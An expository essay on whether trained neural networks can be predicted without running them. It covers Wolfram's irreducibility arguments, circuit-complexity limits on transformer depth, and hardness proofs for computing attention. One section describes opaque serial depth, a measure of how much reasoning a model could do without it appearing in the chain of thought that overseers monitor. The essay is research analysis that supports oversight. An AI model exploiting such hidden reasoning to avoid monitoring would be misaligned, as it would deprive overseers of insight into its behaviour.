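Wolfram's later work includes a long computation whose result can be predicted without running it. His *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, from January 2026, examines all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colors. One of them, machine 378, takes up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on a binary number of n digits, or more than four million when n is 20. It then stops with the number it started with still on its tape. All the machines in this class whose running time grows exponentially compute similarly trivial functions.

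The survey also found eight functions that no machine of this size can compute in fewer than about 2n² steps on the worst inputs. Wolfram proved this by checking every machine, and he calls it a restricted form of irreducibility. A machine with more states might still be faster. Predictors of a trained network can be of any size and design, so nobody can check them all.

### How far the toy systems resemble real networks

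Developers train language models by gradient descent, not random mutation. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest. This difference could matter a great deal, because Wolfram's own results depend on the training method. He also gave the arrays of AND and XOR a survival task with a target of 30 steps, and random mutation again found solutions with no visible mechanism. Then he tried always making the best single change, starting from a uniform grid. This is the closest equivalent of gradient descent in a rule array, and it took a slow but, in his word, "mechanical" path to a solution. So the earlier solutions to this task lacked a visible mechanism partly because he had used random mutation. But the same method got stuck on the step-like function, so we can't infer from these results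 what gradient descent finds in a network with billions of weights.

The experiments also give mixed support to premise 4, that predictable systems must be weaker. The grid with one Rule 146 cell does its task perfectly, so predictability doesn't weaken it on that task. The readable array for Rule 30's update, however, needs extra cells. Wolfram grants that reducible ways of doing what people want from machine learning might exist, but he doubts that training restricted to them would have had the same success. In support, he says that strong guardrails on language models typically seem to reduce their power, but he gives no measurements.

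### Ball on regulation and Havlík on emergence

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, applied Wolfram's argument to regulation soon after Wolfram's essay appeared. A US Senate roadmap for AI policy had suggested that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball replied that neural networks resemble markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed and people can rarely explain in full. He wrote that if Wolfram is right, more interpretable networks will be less powerful, and rules that demand perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well."

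Ball still expects engineers to make the machines "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though possibly never perfectly so. That position is reasonable and doesn't depend on Wolfram's argument. A regulator can measure how often a system wrongly refuses loans without knowing how the system works. Ball's warning applies when the regulator wants to know why the system refused a particular loan, because that requires an explanation.

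Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a related argument about training. He borrows the term "weak emergence" from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who in 1997 called a system's large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from the system's underlying rules but nobody can derive it "except by simulation". This is close to irreducibility, applied to large-scale properties. Havlík hypothesizes that language models' abilities are weakly emergent, so that the only way to find out which abilities a model will acquire is to train it.

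Whether the outcome of training can be predicted is a different question from whether a finished network has shortcuts. Someone might be unable to foresee what training will produce and still find the finished network easy to predict, as with the 50-step arrays. Havlík supports his view with the finding that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the outcome as much as starting from new random weights. But this finding shows sensitivity to initial conditions, which can coexist with a shortcut, as the formula for 4x(1−x) showed. He also describes a partial shortcut for training. A network's average error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data and the computation spent on training increase. Researchers have used small models to forecast the error of much larger ones, but they can't tell from the curve when a particular skill will appear.

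### Proving a limit without simulating

A common argument for pessimism about predicting neural networks is based on the three-body problem. Newton's laws determine how three stars move under one another's gravity, but the motion is often chaotic and no practical formula describes it in general. A large network has far more than three interacting parts, so predicting it would seem hopeless.

The reply is that simulation is only one way to learn about a system. For example, a weight on a spring obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from the resting point, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. Its total energy is ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed. This energy changes at the rate v(m dv/dt + kx), and the equation of motion makes the part in brackets zero, so the energy stays at its initial value E. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight stays within √(2E/k) of the resting point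 at all future times. If k is 2 and E is 9 in matching units, that limit is 3.

The spring is an easy case because it has an exact formula anyway. But three stars conserve energy too. If their total energy is positive, counting the pull of gravity as negative energy, they cannot stay within any fixed distance of one another forever. We know this without calculating their orbits, though finding out which star leaves, and when, may take a long simulation.

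Skeptics doubt that a trained network has anything like conserved energy, and nobody has found such a quantity that governs what a language model writes. But engineers can impose limits from outside the network. If the program that picks each token deletes a certain token from the list of options, the reply will never contain that token, whatever the network computes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, makes the general point in reply to an argument from undecidability. It concedes that no procedure can predict the consequences of running every possible program, but says that programmers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific one and can write code in ways that make this easier.

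This achieves more when the limit can be stated precisely, as with "never output this token", which is a condition on the program alone. Whether a text misleads depends on who reads it and what they already believe, and nobody has turned "never mislead the reader" into a condition that a proof could use.

### Wolfram's replies in 2026

In July 2026, Wolfram restated the trade-off for software in general in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*. He asks why we would run a program if we could completely foresee what it will do. In his view, a program worth running must do something we can't foresee, and he expects that once there is any unforeseeable behavior, there will be a lot of it.

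This argument counts against complete prediction but not partial prediction. We run a sorting program because we don't know what order a list of names belongs in. But we know before running it that the output will be alphabetical and that no name will be missing, which is usually what we mean when we call such a program reliable.

Wolfram's more serious reply is that proving something about a program offers no fundamental advantage over running it. Either may take an unlimited amount of effort, and if the program has a fault, a search for a proof that it works will never succeed. In one of his examples, a small Turing machine adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but turns 63 into 72, so testing it on the first sixty numbers would not reveal the fault.

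But a surprising fault can still follow a regular pattern. A simpler machine in the same essay also seems to add 1, until it turns 7 into 9. Wolfram traced the movements of its head and found that it fails exactly when the number's binary form ends in 111, and he gives a formula for the size of each error. He also proves by induction that some other machines add 1 correctly to every number. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs in a finite argument, which running the machines could never do. His claim that proof has no advantage is about the effort of searching for a proof when nobody knows whether one exists, so a proof that has been found can still be worth more than a set of test runs.

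The essay even contains a proof about a system that looks irreducible. Wolfram studied three-color automata that are supposed to turn a block of n colored cells into a block of 2n. In one of them, the pattern takes about 9n steps to settle, with fluctuations that look random. A white layer at its edge can only stay in place or move left, so the pattern can never spread beyond it. Inside the layer, the cells follow the two-color Rule 122. The layer could stop moving for good only if the activity inside died out, which never happens under Rule 122. So the layer always completes its movement and the automaton always doubles its input, although the proof doesn't give the exact number of steps.

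Wolfram found no such argument for another automaton that looks much the same. He tested it on blocks of up to 100,000 cells and saw no errors, but still could not rule them out. This case is the best support for his side. Proofs exist for some complicated systems, but nobody can count on finding one for a trained system, because training does not select for systems that are easy to prove things about. That is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not establish premise 3, which says that shortcuts are typically absent.

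Efficiency may be a better basis for premise 3 than random sampling. Machine 378 has an enormous shortcut because nothing penalized it for wasting steps, and the same is true of the rule arrays. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and developers train it to make as few errors as possible, so layers that do avoidable work could have been used to reduce errors further. The better training uses the layers, the less computation an outsider can save in producing the same output. But this argument covers only the exact output, and it assumes that training comes close to the best possible use of the layers.

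## How few sequential steps a forward pass contains

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. A model with 80 layers applies the same 80 layers whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt therefore takes much more computation but hardly any more sequential steps. This limits the length of any step-by-step process that one forward pass can carry out.

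### A layer as a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made the limit precise by translating a transformer into a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 or, in the other type of gate, if at most k are. With k = 4, a gate of the first type outputs 1 for 110011. AND, OR, NOT and majority gates are special cases. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with polynomial size and constant depth. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of its length, but the longest path from input to output must stay below a fixed limit.

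In a transformer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates all the vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer scores how relevant the other tokens are, divides the scores by their total so they add up to 1, and uses them as weights in a sum of the vectors. The second stage runs each token's result through a small network like the one that computed Rule 90's update.

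Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a vector takes up at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. A lookup table can replace any function of so few bits, and most of the proof depends on this. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, a vector has 20 bits, so it has n², or about a million, possible values. The lookup table can be built as a circuit with one AND gate for each possible value. For each output bit, an OR gate joins the AND gates for all the values where that bit should be 1. With the NOT gates at the start, the circuit has a depth of 3, however complicated the function is.

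If s is the depth needed to add up n numbers, one layer goes through these steps:

1. Score every pair of tokens, all at the same time (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores for each token (depth s).
3. Divide each score by its total and multiply the vector by the result (depth 3).
4. Add up the weighted vectors (depth s).
5. Apply the small network to each token's result (depth 3).

A layer has depth 9 + 2s, and a pass through d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the 3 is for turning tokens into vectors. Threshold gates can add n numbers of this size, with the rounding that computers use, at a depth that doesn't depend on n, so the depth of the whole pass doesn't depend on n either. AND, OR and NOT gates alone would not be enough, because a constant-depth circuit with polynomially many of them can't compute whether most of n bits are 1.

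Nobody could build this circuit for a real model. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, a vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, so a lookup table would need 2¹⁸⁴³² entries. The proof limits the depth of the computation but doesn't provide a way to do it with fewer resources.

The assumption about precision is necessary, because earlier work had shown that a transformer with infinitely precise numbers can carry out any computation. It is also looser than real models require, since they use 16 or 32 bits for each number, however long the prompt is. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.

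If TC0 is smaller than P, as complexity theorists widely believe, no transformer can solve a P-complete problem in a single pass for inputs of every length. Such problems include predicting Rule 110 and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that this limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model might still solve all the instances of practical interest. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output, because each new token adds another pass.

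### Composing 1,024 permutations

Five cups stand in a row, and each of 1,024 instructions rearranges them. In what order do the cups end up?

Any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. For example, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BACDE and then BCADE, so the two swaps together move the first cup to third place. They do this whatever order the cups were in before, so someone can combine the last two instructions on the list without knowing where the cups will be by then. Combining the instructions one by one takes 1,023 sequential steps. Combining them in pairs, like the lamp's digits in the first section, takes the same number of combinations but only ten sequential rounds.

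The lamp needs even less depth. Because the order of the digits doesn't matter, a circuit of threshold gates can count the ones and check whether the count is odd, all at constant depth. Counting isn't enough for the cups, where the order of the instructions matters.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out how much depth such processes need in general. They studied finite automata, which have a fixed number of states, read one symbol at a time and change state according to a table. The lamp has two states and the row of cups has 120. They call a transformer a shortcut to an automaton if it gives the correct states and its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of symbols.

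Combining in pairs works for every finite automaton, so each one has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Many automata also have a shortcut of constant depth. This follows from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that these automata can be built from counters that wrap around, like the lamp, and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite. The layers may have to be very wide, because their width in this construction grows exponentially with the number of states. A constant-depth shortcut exists for four cups, but not for five unless TC0 equals the complexity class NC1, which theorists doubt.

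Constant depth is surprisingly sufficient for some tasks. Suppose a robot in a corridor steps left or right on command and stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. Counting the commands doesn't give its position, because some of them had no effect. But two sufficiently wide layers can compute the position for a corridor of any length and any number of commands. Roughly, they find the last time the robot was at a wall and count from there.

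Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds such shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata, including the five cups. Training was unstable, but for every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy. The networks could not have memorized the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

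Wolfram expected training to produce processes without shortcuts. Here gradient descent found a shortcut each time, at least in the number of sequential steps. This was nearly unavoidable, since a 16-layer network can't carry out 100 updates at one per layer. But even when a network reproduces an automaton's result in fewer sequential steps, there may be no easier way to predict the network's own output. In this case there is one for ordinary inputs, because looking up 100 transitions in the automaton's table takes far less work than running the network and gives the same answer more than 99 percent of the time.

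This prediction fails on unfamiliar inputs. The networks trained on the lamp task had seen lists in which about half the digits were ones, and their accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from half. Apparently they counted the ones and had learned which counts are odd only for the counts that came up in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training. Predicting these errors requires knowing something about how the particular network does the task, as well as knowing the task itself.

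### How many layers are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, are enough for a transformer to answer any yes-or-no question that a finite automaton can answer about n symbols, such as whether the cups end up in their original order. For 1,024 instructions, this gives 45 layers. Each doubling of the list adds only four layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers are enough for 262,144.

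These figures are for weights chosen by hand, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on 100 million sequences from a version of the cup problem that uses half of the 120 rearrangements. They recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95 percent accurate. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that distance required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. On this trend, a sequence of 1,024 rearrangements would require about 32 layers.

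Making the layers wider helped much less. In networks with six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors of more than 10⁴⁴ numbers to handle 1,024 rearrangements. Depth therefore limits what a trained network does in one pass, and extra width is a poor substitute for it on this task.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

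A network with a fixed number of layers can't compose arbitrarily many permutations, but twenty rounds are enough for a million of them, so it would be odd to call the problem sequential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses a stricter standard. It calls a problem parallel if it belongs to NC, where depth may grow as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, and inherently serial otherwise. Its hypothesis is that many important machine learning tasks are inherently serial, and that progress on them therefore requires models to take more steps in sequence because more parallel computation is not enough.

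The paper's proposed examples are cellular automata, the mechanics of many bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The case for cellular automata relies on the P-completeness of rules such as Rule 110, but P-completeness excludes only drastic reductions in depth. Similarly, suitably placed billiard balls can carry out any computation by colliding, so a fast parallel method for predicting every arrangement of balls would also speed up every other computation. For mathematics, the paper treats a word problem as a network of arithmetic operations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. Evaluating such networks is P-complete when they can be arbitrarily large, so this argument does not rule out a model solving a school problem with five operations in one pass.

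The paper states two limits on its claims that matter for prediction. First, the claims concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still work for most instances that come up in practice. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough and may take far fewer sequential steps than the exact one.

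The paper also proves a theorem about diffusion models, which are common in image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network many times in sequence, perhaps a thousand, removing some of the noise each time. If the network is in TC0, then any problem the model can solve with high probability is also in TC0, even if the model uses infinitely many runs.

The proof relies on an earlier result about how quickly the runs converge. After T runs, the distribution of outputs differs from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. If the output has a fixed size, a fixed number of runs comes close enough, and because each run has constant depth, so does the whole computation. Extra runs also soon stop helping in practice. One model that estimates distances in images did about as well with 5 runs as with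 100. The theorem thus proves that a process that appears to need many sequential steps can be approximated in a fixed number, provided that the network is well trained and the output doesn't grow with the problem. It therefore doesn't apply to a diffusion model that writes longer and longer texts.

### Counting the steps in real models

TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and gives no number for a particular model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind supplied one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They were interested in oversight. Safety researchers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, for signs of bad behavior. They can miss reasoning that never appears as text, so it helps to know how long such reasoning can be.

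A network's depth can be defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as "replace negatives with zero" to a single number. The circuit's size can grow at most polynomially with the number of weights, since otherwise a giant lookup table would make every network shallow. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the longest such path lies within a single forward pass.

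Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the network as its developers wrote it. Their algorithm starts at a readable output and traces the computation backward until it reaches something else readable. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to the largest depth among its inputs. A sum of m numbers counts as ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

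Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The output unit does the same without the last step, so it takes 3 steps. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

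The sequential steps in the Gemma 3 models were counted both by hand and with an automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours but misses some ways of saving steps.

| Model | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest of these models has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The depths are for the longest prompt each model accepts, but prompt length has little effect on them. Doubling it adds 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

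In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a more specific version of the measure, which first appeared in a blog post in September 2026. Their gates can apply any function to two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. They count a point in the model as readable if training first taught the model to produce ordinary text, code or similar material there, and developers did not later add new symbols without human meanings or make the model treat its tokens as some other type of data. Text that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable. This is a weakness in a measure of oversight, but it lets developers calculate the number before training begins.

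By this count, the upper bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954 sequential steps. The model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 73 steps. The other 4 cover the whole prompt and take 79 steps each. Choosing the next token takes 32 more, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. Most of the steps come from long sums. For example, adding up 1,152 products would ordinarily take 11 steps, but two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, which saves one step. The March method gave 4,490 for the same model, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

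For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a prompt of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the number of sequential steps in a forward pass as L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17). With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps.

Among open-weight models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000. Across these models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. There is less evidence for closed models, but they cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

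One of the highest figures, for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is partly an artifact. The model repeats a normalization procedure, which adds 200 steps in each of 61 layers. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition.

The depth can rise much faster if a model passes vectors instead of text from one step to the next. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Google's DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of text in up to 48 rounds, passes on both tokens and vectors. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the March calculator to get an upper bound of 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the vectors count as readable,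 the bound falls to 23,571. Engels and colleagues could rebuild each vector from its eight most probable tokens without reducing the model's benchmark scores, which gives some support for counting the vectors as readable.

The lower figure may be the right one for an overseer who reads the intermediate states. Someone predicting the finished text from the prompt alone doesn't have them, so the relevant length is that of the whole computation, whether or not a person could have followed it.

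### What a few thousand steps can hold

If each row of Rule 30 takes at least one step, a pass with 4,490 steps can compute at most 4,490 rows. Wolfram needed a billion rows to compute a billion cells of the center column. So a forward pass can't carry out a long process that must go through every step in order. If a network gives the result of such a process in one pass, either the process had a shortcut or the network has memorized the answer.

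A forward pass with few sequential steps can still do a lot of computation. Gemma 3 1B performs roughly two billion operations for each token, which is more than 400,000 for each of its 4,490 steps. In a more extreme example, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. It finds all pairs connected by one link, then by up to two, four, eight and so on, each time by looking for a midpoint between the two points. For 1,024 points this takes only 38 layers, but the transformer needs n³ extra tokens, more than a billion, to check every combination of start, midpoint and end.

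A shallow computation can also lack a short description. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the roughly one million possible 20-bit inputs and record the results in a lookup table. A circuit of depth 3 can compute this function, but the function almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table. Trained networks are not random tables, but their small depth alone doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a simpler account of what they compute.

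Predicting a single pass without running it would save little time, because a computer with enough processors can complete a few thousand sequential steps in a fraction of a second. A useful shortcut would have to reduce the total number of operations.

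## Whether a forward pass can be computed with less work

We can estimate the number of operations in a forward pass from the size of the network. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, so the weights take about two operations each. Attention adds more operations because every layer compares each token with all the earlier ones.

A model roughly the size of Meta's Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Applying the weights takes about 16 billion operations per token. In each layer, scoring one pair of tokens takes about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, and using the score in the weighted sum takes the same number again. That is about 16,000 operations per pair, or 524,000 over all 32 layers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs.

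| Prompt length | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Attention accounts for less than 2 percent of the total work for the shortest prompt and more than 60 percent for the longest. Most proven results about avoiding this work concern attention.

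### Hiding a search in the attention heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, each with its own parameters. A head turns each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To score token j for token i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the products. It then takes the exponential of each score, turns the results into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. With L layers, H heads per layer and N tokens, computing every head separately takes time proportional to about L·H·N² if the vectors are short.

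*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can save time on transformers in general by computing the attention heads together, if a certain search problem is as hard as it seems. Such a saving might have been expected because a layer can add up the heads' outputs and needs only the total. A similar saving exists for matrix products. With the fastest known methods, computing the sum of n products of n-by-n matrices takes about n^3.251 operations, while computing the n products separately takes about n^3.372.

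In the search problem, we have three lists of strings of zeros and ones, and we want to know whether we can pick one string from each list so that no position has a 1 in all three. Such a triple is called orthogonal. For example, 1100, 0110 and 0011 are orthogonal, because the first two share a 1 only in second place, where the third has a 0. If we replace the third string with 0111, all three have a 1 in second place, so the triple is no longer orthogonal. If each list has n strings, the obvious method checks all n³ triples. The 3-OV (orthogonal vectors) Hypothesis is that, when the strings' length is proportional to log n, no method can solve the problem in n^2.99 steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 3.

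Saha and colleagues build a transformer that carries out this search. Lists A and B have N strings each, and list C has L·H strings, one for each head. Token i holds the ith string of A, the ith string of B and the number 1. One extra token holds only zeros and the number 2.

In the head assigned to a string c, the query for token i is the negative of that token's A string, and the key for token j is that token's B string, set to 0 wherever c has a 0. The score is therefore minus the number of positions where all three strings have a 1, so an orthogonal triple scores 0 and any other triple scores below 0. The extra token always scores 0. Each token's value is the 1 or 2 it holds.

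Suppose for now that a head averages the values of the top-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. If no string in B forms an orthogonal triple with c and the A string of token i, only the extra token has the top score, and the head outputs 2. If exactly one string in B does, the head averages 1 and 2 and outputs 1.5. More matches bring the output closer to 1. Real attention also gives some weight to lower-scoring tokens, but multiplying the queries by a large enough number makes that weight negligible.

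Each head adds its output to a slot in the token's vector that no head reads. After the last layer, the slots of the N ordinary tokens add up to 2NHL if there is no orthogonal triple, and to at most 2NHL − ½ if there is one. An algorithm that could compute any transformer's output in time L·H·N^1.99, with an error of at most 1/(10N) in each slot, would give this sum to within 0.1, which is accurate enough to tell the two cases apart. It could therefore be used to search the lists faster than the 3-OV Hypothesis allows.

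With 1,000 tokens and 1,024 heads, one forward pass of this network searches about a billion triples. Since no head uses the output of earlier layers, all the heads could run at once in a single layer. The network's serial depth can therefore be cut sharply, even though its total work can't be.

### The hypothesis behind the theorem

The theorem by Saha and colleagues follows from either the 3-OV Hypothesis or the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which implies the 3-OV Hypothesis. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for up to k variables and is met when at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no method can reduce this to, say, 2^(0.99n) steps once k is large enough.

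In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that SETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem for any fixed k in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n. This also refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns conditions on three variables. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof.

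The theorem about transformers now depends on the 3-OV Hypothesis alone. That hypothesis could still be true if SETH is false, because the implication runs only from SETH to the hypothesis. To turn a satisfiability problem into a search for orthogonal triples, we divide the variables into three groups and write one string for each way of setting the variables in a group, with a 0 for each condition the setting meets and a 1 for each condition it doesn't. An orthogonal triple then gives a setting of all the variables that meets every condition. A fast search for triples would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, but a fast method for satisfiability need not help with arbitrary lists of strings. EPFL's lecture notes *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* (2021) made the same point about pairs of strings, where SETH could be false while the hypothesis about orthogonal vectors remained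 true.

Still, there is less reason to trust the 3-OV Hypothesis than when Saha and colleagues wrote their paper. SETH no longer supports it, and two comparable hypotheses were also refuted in October. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n² to tell whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and another that takes about n^2.9995 steps instead of n³ to find the shortest paths between all pairs of n points. Williams lists several other hypotheses that fail as a result, none of them about orthogonal vectors.

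These two improvements are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², even ignoring the new method's overhead. If someone refuted the 3-OV Hypothesis by a similar margin, the theorem would rest on a false assumption, but the result might not provide a useful shortcut for transformers.

### Networks with long vectors

That theorem applies when the vectors are much shorter than the prompt. If the vectors are about as long as the prompt, computing a head is roughly as hard as multiplying two N-by-N matrices. The schoolbook method takes about N³ operations, and the fastest known method takes about N^2.3714. The lowest exponent that any method can approach, written ω, is at least 2 because the result has N² entries, but nobody knows whether it is larger.

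For these networks, Saha and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on 3-OV or SETH. If ω is larger than 2, computing the network takes at least about L·H·N^ω operations, as many as computing each head separately with the best possible matrix multiplication. (If ω is exactly 2, the theorem based on 3-OV gives the matching bound.)

The proof covers only programs that carry out a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, exponentials and logarithms on exact numbers. All known methods of computing transformers can be written this way. But ordinary programs can also branch, look up values in tables and manipulate individual bits, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether these operations would reduce the work.

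The main difficulty in the proof is that the network outputs only sums over all its heads, and a sum can take less work to compute than its parts. Saha and colleagues recover the parts by taking derivatives. For example, suppose a program computes F = e^(x+c) + e^(y+d), where c and d are extra inputs. At c = d = 0, the derivative of F with respect to c is e^x, whose logarithm is x. The derivative with respect to d gives y in the same way.

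Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that a program for one output can be converted into a program for all of its derivatives that is at most a constant factor longer. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the derivatives used in training, relies on the same idea. Saha and colleagues extended this result to programs with exponentials and logarithms. In their proof, the entries of L·H separate matrix products take the place of x and y. A program that computed the transformer in few operations could therefore be converted into one that computed all of these products in few operations. An earlier theorem shows that computing independent products together can't take much less work than computing them one at a time.

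### When attention can be approximated faster

Some kinds of attention can be approximated with much less work than computing them in full. Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that when the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough, the time to approximate a head grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition. When the number of entries in each vector is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens, the entries must stay below a limit that grows more slowly than the square root of log n.

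The method replaces the exponential with a polynomial. Suppose that each query q and each key k is a single number, and that their product is always small. Then e^(qk) is close to 1 + qk. For a product of 0.1, for example, the exact value is about 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If the tokens have keys k₁, k₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, the weighted sum for a query q is

(1 + qk₁)v₁ + (1 + qk₂)v₂ + … = (v₁ + v₂ + …) + q(k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …).

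Neither bracket on the right contains q, so we can compute both once and reuse them for every query. For 100,000 tokens, this takes several hundred thousand operations, while comparing all the pairs takes billions. Larger scores require polynomials with more terms, and the number soon becomes unmanageable.

If all of a head's scores are small, it spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens, but the search for orthogonal triples needs a head that can pick out one token among thousands. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) points out that trained heads often do concentrate on a few tokens.

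Gupta and colleagues found a method that also works for large scores. For each query, it discards the keys whose scores are too far below the highest to matter and uses a polynomial for the rest, whose scores lie in a narrow range. Its running time grows roughly as n^(2−1/d), where d is the length of the head's queries and keys. For d = 2 and 100,000 tokens, this cuts the work by a factor of about 300, ignoring overhead. But a model like the one in the table typically has d = 128, and this cuts the work by less than 10 percent. The method would also help if d were large but the queries or keys were all combinations of a few fixed vectors.

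Haverbeck and colleagues asked whether even a crude approximation is hard to guarantee. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, answering ½ every time is never wrong by more than ½. They proved that, if SETH holds, no method can guarantee a smaller error for all inputs in substantially less than n² time. Under the same assumption, they showed that preparing the keys and values in advance would not make each new query much faster to answer. Since SETH is false, both results need a proof that doesn't rely on it, although refuting SETH does not by itself provide a fast method. Even with such a proof, the results would not rule out approximations that work well on ordinary text.

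### How close this comes to irreducibility

The theorem based on 3-OV is the closest result to a proof of irreducibility for transformers. It covers networks with many layers and rules out much faster programs of any design, including programs that never compute the individual heads. But it applies to transformers as a class, so a much faster program could still exist for a particular trained model.

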